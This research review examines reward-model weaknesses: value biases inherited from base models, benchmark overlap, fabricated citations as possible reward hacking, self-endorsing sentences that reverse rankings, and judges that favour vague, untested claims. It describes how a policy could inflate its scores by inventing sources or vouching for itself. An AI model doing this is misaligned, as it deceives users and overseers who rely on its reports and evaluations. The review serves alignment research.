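A reward model could favour answers from related models because it has kept some of their preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading open reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used 54 differently worded questions asking for the greatest or worst thing ever in one word, and ranked 263 words by the scores they received as answers. Psychologists had classified the words as relating to agency, such as "success" and "skills", or to communion, such as "love" and "friends".

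For the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the negative questions. The effects were medium-sized, with averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores does not affect the ranks within that prompt.

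The ten reward models also had different developers and training data, which could have produced the pattern. One comparison in the earlier token search by Christian and colleagues avoids this problem, because the same developer had trained both reward models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

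The difference was also present before any preference training. The pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave the two kinds of word different probabilities in the same pattern. The 2026 study makes the connection to reward with a standard result about RLHF. A policy trained to the optimum satisfies

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β × r(x, y))

where β sets how strongly training follows the reward. Taking logarithms gives

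r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(new probability / old probability) + c(x)

Given any two language models, this formula gives the reward that would have turned the first into the second. But it assigns a large reward to a very rare token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, even though neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 then scores 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.48, and the rare token scores almost zero.

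With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting token. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes. The difference generally grew with model size, so choosing a larger base model does not remove it.

Finally, they trained their own reward models on both families, using the same settings and data for each, and varied the source and amount of data between runs. They report that the difference appeared again and was "surprisingly durable". A similar experiment could show whether reactions to author labels come from pretraining, but this one measured preferences between words and included no labels.

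The result seems to conflict with the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, in which reward models with different initial biases became similar after training on the same Reddit comments. The training data may explain the difference. The Reddit comparisons directly tested the preference being measured, but general preference data seldom compares an answer about freedom with one about love, so training on it is unlikely to change a model's preference between them.

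Inherited values could also produce the bias that Malik and colleagues found. If Llama's answers mention freedom and achievement more often, a reward model that has kept Llama's preferences will score those answers higher even if it cannot recognise Llama. Neither study tested this link, and one-word answers lack most of what a reward model normally scores.

Reward models also inherit abilities from their base models. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from different base models on the same combined preference data. The best one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% on their maths questions and 79.8% on safety, while the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 61.7% on maths and 89.6% on safety.

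### Benchmarks that share authors with the training data

A test of a reward model is supposed to measure how well it judges new answers. If the new answers come from the same chatbots as the training answers, the reward model can do well by applying what it has learned about each chatbot's style. In an invented benchmark, 60% of the pairs set a strong chatbot against a weak one, and the strong one wins 80% of those. The other pairs are between equals. A reward model that knows only the styles of the strong and weak chatbots scores

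0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

The reward model would score 50% on answers from chatbots whose styles it has never encountered. On the benchmark, 18 points of its score would have come from knowledge that does not help it judge a new chatbot's answers or choose between two answers from the same chatbot.

None of the studies discussed here measured the size of this effect on a real benchmark. Verhoeven and colleagues cite RewardBench 2, where leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on its predecessor, as a sign that older tests overlapped with training data. But RewardBench 2 only removed overlapping prompts and did not remove overlapping authors. Its answers come from 20 models and some human writers, so it could still reward knowledge of particular chatbots. Scores may also be lower because its questions are harder and most ask for the best of four answers, where guessing gives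 25% instead of 50%.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question, all written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, so recognizing the author couldn't help. Reward models with higher benchmark scores also chose better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. The benchmark's ranking of reward models therefore can't depend mainly on author recognition. But author recognition could still raise every reward model's score by the same few points, which wouldn't change the correlation.

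Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out particular answering models, but they did not try it. PRISM would allow such a test. Researchers could set aside seven of the 21 models and train only on pairs in which neither answer comes from them. They would test on pairs in which both do, because a reward model that knows one of the two authors still has an advantage. If every combination of two different models were equally common, the shares would be:

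| Pairs of different models | Share of pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the 14 remaining models | 43% | Training |
| One from each group | 47% | Left out |
| Both from the seven held-out models | 10% | Testing |

A second reward model would train on the same number of pairs, drawn from all 21 chatbots but with no users in common with the test pairs. If it did better than the first on the test pairs, the difference would estimate how much it helps to train on responses from the chatbots in those pairs. Repeating the test with different groups of seven would show whether the result depends on which chatbots the researchers set aside.

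Some of that benefit might be legitimate, because exposure to a chatbot's answers may help a reward model detect the chatbot's typical mistakes rather than just reward its style. Pairs in which the same chatbot wrote both answers can help separate these effects, since a general preference for that chatbot would not favor either answer. If familiarity improved accuracy only on pairs by different authors, style would be the more likely explanation. Researchers would have to compare pairs with similar gaps in human ratings, because two answers by one chatbot are often closer in quality.

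They should also hold out related chatbots together. Two versions of one model may share many habits, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that reward models overrate a whole class of preference-optimised chatbots. Removing only one of these from the training data would leave most of the familiar style in place, so the test would underestimate how much the reward model had gained from that style.

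## What an output says about its own sources and checks

Nobody attaches the label "expert" to a policy's answers during training, but the policy can write "according to a 2019 review", "I ran the tests and they all pass" or "this advice is safe for everyone". The reward model scores these claims as part of the answer. Apart from style, they are the only cues about provenance that the policy controls.

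A bonus for naming a source still affects training under GRPO because only some answers in a group name one, so the policy learns to name sources more often. A reward model that can't detect false claims about sources rewards them as much as true ones. False claims are easier to produce, because the policy can make up a plausible title instead of recalling a real paper.

Annotators who look up sources can counteract this, but only if enough of them do so. Suppose an invented citation adds 0.5 points to an answer's score with annotators who don't check and takes off 2 points with those who do. If a share q of annotators check, and the fitted score is roughly the average of the two reactions, the invented citation earns

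0.5 × (1 − q) − 2q = 0.5 − 2.5q

which is positive as long as fewer than 20% of annotators check. A reward model that can't tell invented citations from real ones would also spread the penalty over the real ones.

### Invented citations before and after training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured how often language models invent sources at different stages of training. The preregistered study tested twelve open models (three pretrained models, each at four stages of development) on 900 questions about American case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi used databases and an LLM judge with web search to check whether the cited works existed.

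When given only the question, the models that had gone through further training invented at least one citation in 34% of their answers. This rose to 74% when they were asked for at least two citations, but only to about 45% when they were asked for a long, detailed answer. The three pretrained models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, so the share of their answers with an invented citation fell from 9% to under 1%. But that share rose from 48% to 72% for Qwen2.5 72B, another pretrained model, which Naboulsi added later.

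Most of the increase in invented citations came before any preference training. Compared with the pretrained models, the odds of an invented citation were 10 times higher after fine-tuning on example answers and 17 times higher after preference training, with wide and overlapping margins of error. The number of citations per answer, real or invented, showed a clearer further increase after preference training.

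| Model family | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on examples | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

Preference training increased the number of citations by 53% to 75%, which is expected if the preference data favoured answers with sources. But Naboulsi did not vary the reward, and says the study cannot show that reward caused the invented sources. Models that follow instructions more readily would also invent more sources when asked for ones they can't accurately provide. Naboulsi had predicted a steeper rise for obscure works than for well-known ones, on the theory that the incentive to invent is strongest there, but the results did not show one.

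The percentages are uncertain because, in a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, about a fifth of the citations the LLM judge flagged as fabricated were real. The differences between conditions are more reliable.

### A preference model that counts citations

Naboulsi also tested whether an evaluator that never checks sources would favour models that invent more of them. The evaluator was a logistic regression with four inputs: the number of citations, how well they follow a standard format, and how many plausible author names and publication venues they contain. Naboulsi trained it on 14,400 Tülu 3 answers, half of them from models that had gone through further training, apparently to tell the two halves apart. Naboulsi then used it to choose between the pretrained OLMo 2 and its final version on 3,600 pairs of answers.

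| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Chose the final version |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,600 | 85.8% |
| Citation counts differ by at most one | 2,283 | 78.8% |
| Citation counts are equal | 904 | 51.6% |

The second row is the control that Naboulsi registered in advance. It turned out to be too loose, because it still allows an answer with one citation to be compared with an answer with none, which is the most common difference between these two models. Naboulsi added the third row after seeing the data.

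Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties. The final version won 38 of the other 48, and the pretrained model won 10. Counting each tie as half a win gives the final version a win rate of (38 + 428) / 904, or 51.55%. Naboulsi concludes that the evaluator rewards the number of citations and that a scholarly appearance adds almost nothing.

The first half of that conclusion is sound, but the ties provide little evidence for the second. The final OLMo 2 cited nothing in about 850 of its 3,600 answers, and the pretrained version cited nothing in 95% of its answers. So most of the ties are probably pairs in which neither answer cites anything, which leaves the evaluator no citations to compare. A test of appearance needs pairs in which both answers cite equally often and one set of citations looks more convincing.

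Naboulsi's evaluator is also only a stand-in for a reward model, which would read the whole answer and learn from people's choices. The evaluator read only the citations and apparently learned which kind of model had written them. Its 85.8% shows that further training makes models cite more, in a way that carries over from one model family to another, but not how much weight people, or reward models trained on their choices, give to a citation.

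A reward model might be able to learn to tell real sources from invented ones. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal states of Tülu 3 8B as it processed citations from its own answers. When given one invented and one real citation, from questions it had not seen, the classifier rated the invented one as more likely to be fake 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The model's internal states therefore contain some information about whether a citation is invented, and preference data that penalised fake sources could teach a reward model to use it. But the classifier used the states of the model that had written the citations, and a different network may not contain the same information.

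### Answers that vouch for themselves

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested scalar reward models, starting with pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked correctly. The researchers added a warning to the end of the better answer, such as "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading," and an endorsement to the end of the worse one, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users." They left the prompt and the rest of both answers unchanged.

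The pairs came from Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of initially correct rankings that the added sentences reversed.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 36.0 | 85.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 4B) | 33.1 | 71.9 |
| Beaver 7B | 76.0 | 99.4 |

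A fourth reward model, which its developers had deliberately trained on partly corrupted data, was less susceptible, at 26.6% and 23.9%.

The harmlessness figures are more trustworthy than the TruthfulQA figures. On TruthfulQA, the three reward models in the table ranked only 14% to 28% of the pairs correctly to begin with, far below chance. This may be partly because the researchers labelled a model-written answer as wrong if its wording was too far from a reference answer, and a correct answer can also be worded very differently.

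Even the harmlessness figures are a kind of maximum, because the researchers tried up to five pairs of sentences on each comparison and counted a reversal if any pair worked. They also added the warning and the endorsement together, so their separate effects are unknown. A policy in training can endorse its own answer but can't put a warning on competing answers, so the relevant effect is that of the endorsement alone. Measuring it would take one more score per answer, plus a neutral closing sentence as a control.

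Some reversals may not be errors. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* treats the added sentences as irrelevant to which answer people would prefer. An empty endorsement is indeed no evidence of quality, since a bad answer can include it as easily as a good one. But when an assistant says its own answer "contains biased or unreliable information", as in another of the warnings, the reader has a reason to look elsewhere. Readers may also dislike an answer that recommends something and then warns against itself. If reward models penalize all warnings, a policy trained on them could learn to leave out honest ones.

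The proposed repair leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a correction to its score. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the reward model's internal state as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once, supplies the inputs. The corrected score is

r(x, y) + w · z(x, y) + b

where z holds the rescaled features of the answer, and w and b are learned. Training pushes the corrected scores to rank the manipulated pairs correctly by a margin of at least 1, and penalises any correction to ordinary answers.

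On harmlessness pairs held out from this training, the correction restored 81% of the reversed rankings for the Llama-based Skywork model, 95% for the Qwen-based one and all of them for Beaver. It also disturbed about 4%, 6% and 13%, respectively, of the rankings that had been right without any added sentences. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point for each model.

The training pairs always put the warning on the better answer and the endorsement on the worse one, so the correction can succeed by learning to add points for warnings and subtract them for endorsements. A reward model corrected this way might raise the score of a dangerous answer that carries a deserved warning. Testing it on pairs with the warning and endorsement swapped, or with the same sentence on both answers, would show whether this happens.

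The correction also depends on detecting the manipulation. It restored 81% of the Llama-based model's reversed rankings when the manipulation used familiar sentences, but only 69% when it used mock editorial notes about accuracy that shared no vocabulary with those sentences. A policy that keeps trying new wordings during training could find some that the correction misses.

### Checks that leave no trace in the text

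An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and give no credit to a claim that someone has actually checked. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) found signs of this in an LLM judge that compared research ideas.

The study took 26 early versions of research ideas and compared two developments of each. One was the version that the original researchers carried out and published. The other was a rewrite by a language model that had no search tools and ran no experiments. The same model wrote both descriptions in the same format, basing the description of the published version on its abstract with the results removed. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the two verdicts agreed.

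| Criterion | Researchers' version | Untested rewrite | Verdicts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Excitement | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Effectiveness | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Overall | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Novelty, with literature search | 13 | 9 | 4 |

The feasibility result is the most informative, because the researchers had shown that their version was feasible by carrying it out. The judge still chose the untested rewrite more often, by 16 to 8, although that difference could be due to chance.

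Li and Chen conclude that a judge that reads only the final text often can't distinguish a tested idea from an untested one. This follows partly from the design, because they had removed the results and the text gave no sign that anyone had tested the idea. A tested idea also isn't necessarily better, so some of the ten rewrites that won overall may have deserved to win, and no human experts judged the pairs. The rewrites were also longer, averaging 641 words against 504, and a language model had reconstructed 21 of the 26 starting points.

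Letting the judge search the literature didn't solve the problem. For the last row, the judge extracted each version's novelty claims and searched for earlier work. The researchers' claims were specific enough for the search to find similar papers, which counted against them. Several of the rewrite's claims were so general that the search found no match, and the judge didn't challenge them. Training a policy against such a judge would reward vague claims. Li and Chen recommend recording unmatched claims as unsupported, so that a failed search no longer counts in their favour.

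Citations can even lower a score. In a small pilot with three ideas, the judge penalised one version on the grounds that the papers it cited had already reported its main hypothesis. A competing version made bolder claims without a literature search and won on novelty. Prior work does make an idea less novel, so part of this reaction is reasonable. But the judge penalised the version that disclosed its prior work and could not tell whether the other version's idea had any. Naboulsi's evaluator, by contrast, could only reward citations for being there. So whether a policy gains by citing depends on what the evaluator is judging.

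### Measuring a claim by rewriting the answer twice

A warning at the end of an answer is easy to add or remove, but many claims about sources and checks run through the whole text, as when a programmer explains a fix by describing the result of each test. Removing such a claim means having a language model rewrite the answer, and the rewriter usually changes other things too. It may fix a typo or a clumsy sentence, and the reward model may respond to that change.

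Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed a solution in *RATE*, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. The rewriter first removes the claim from an answer that has it, then puts it back into the result. The comparison leaves out the original and uses the two rewrites:

effect of the claim = average of [r(x, claim removed and put back) − r(x, claim removed)]

In this example with invented numbers, the claim is worth 0.4 points and the rewriter's smoother prose is worth 0.5.

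| Version of the answer | Contains the claim | Smoother prose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | 3.0 |
| Claim removed | No | Yes | 3.1 |
| Claim removed and put back | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 3.0 − 3.1 = −0.1, as if the claim had slightly lowered the score, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0.4.

The method works only if the rewriter's side effects are the same after one pass as after two. If the second pass improves the prose enough to add another 0.2 to the reward, the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Running the method on answers that never contained the claim provides a check. The rewriter adds the claim and then removes it, so the version without the claim has been rewritten twice, and the same improvement lowers the estimate to 0.2. A large difference between the two estimates may mean that the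 side effects don't cancel, but it may also mean that the claim matters more in some answers than in others.

A rewriter that puts a citation back may invent one, so the estimate would measure the effect of citing any source, real or invented. To test whether a reward model distinguishes real citations from invented ones, researchers could skip the rewriter and change only the reference, using a real paper that supports the statement in one version and an invented paper in the same format in the other. A good reward model would score the answer with the real reference highest, the same answer with no reference second, and the answer with the invented reference lowest.

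Researchers could also train a reward model on such pairs. If they add claims at random and keep the original preferences, as Kumar and colleagues did with statements of identity, the reward model learns to ignore the claims. It then stops rewarding false claims, but also true ones, so training a policy on its scores would do little to encourage looking things up. Researchers can avoid that problem by labelling the answer that cites the real source as better, but someone has to check which sources are real.

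Naboulsi's experience suggests that this step is difficult to automate. On a sample of 50 citations, lookups in five databases matched the hand-assigned labels only 46% of the time. Adding the judge with web search raised agreement to 96%, though calling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a second sample, which had many more invented citations and was weighted to represent the whole collection, the full procedure was right 72% of the time, compared with 55% for calling every citation real. A reward model trained on labels of that quality would learn to reward real sources, but also whatever makes an invented source hard to detect.
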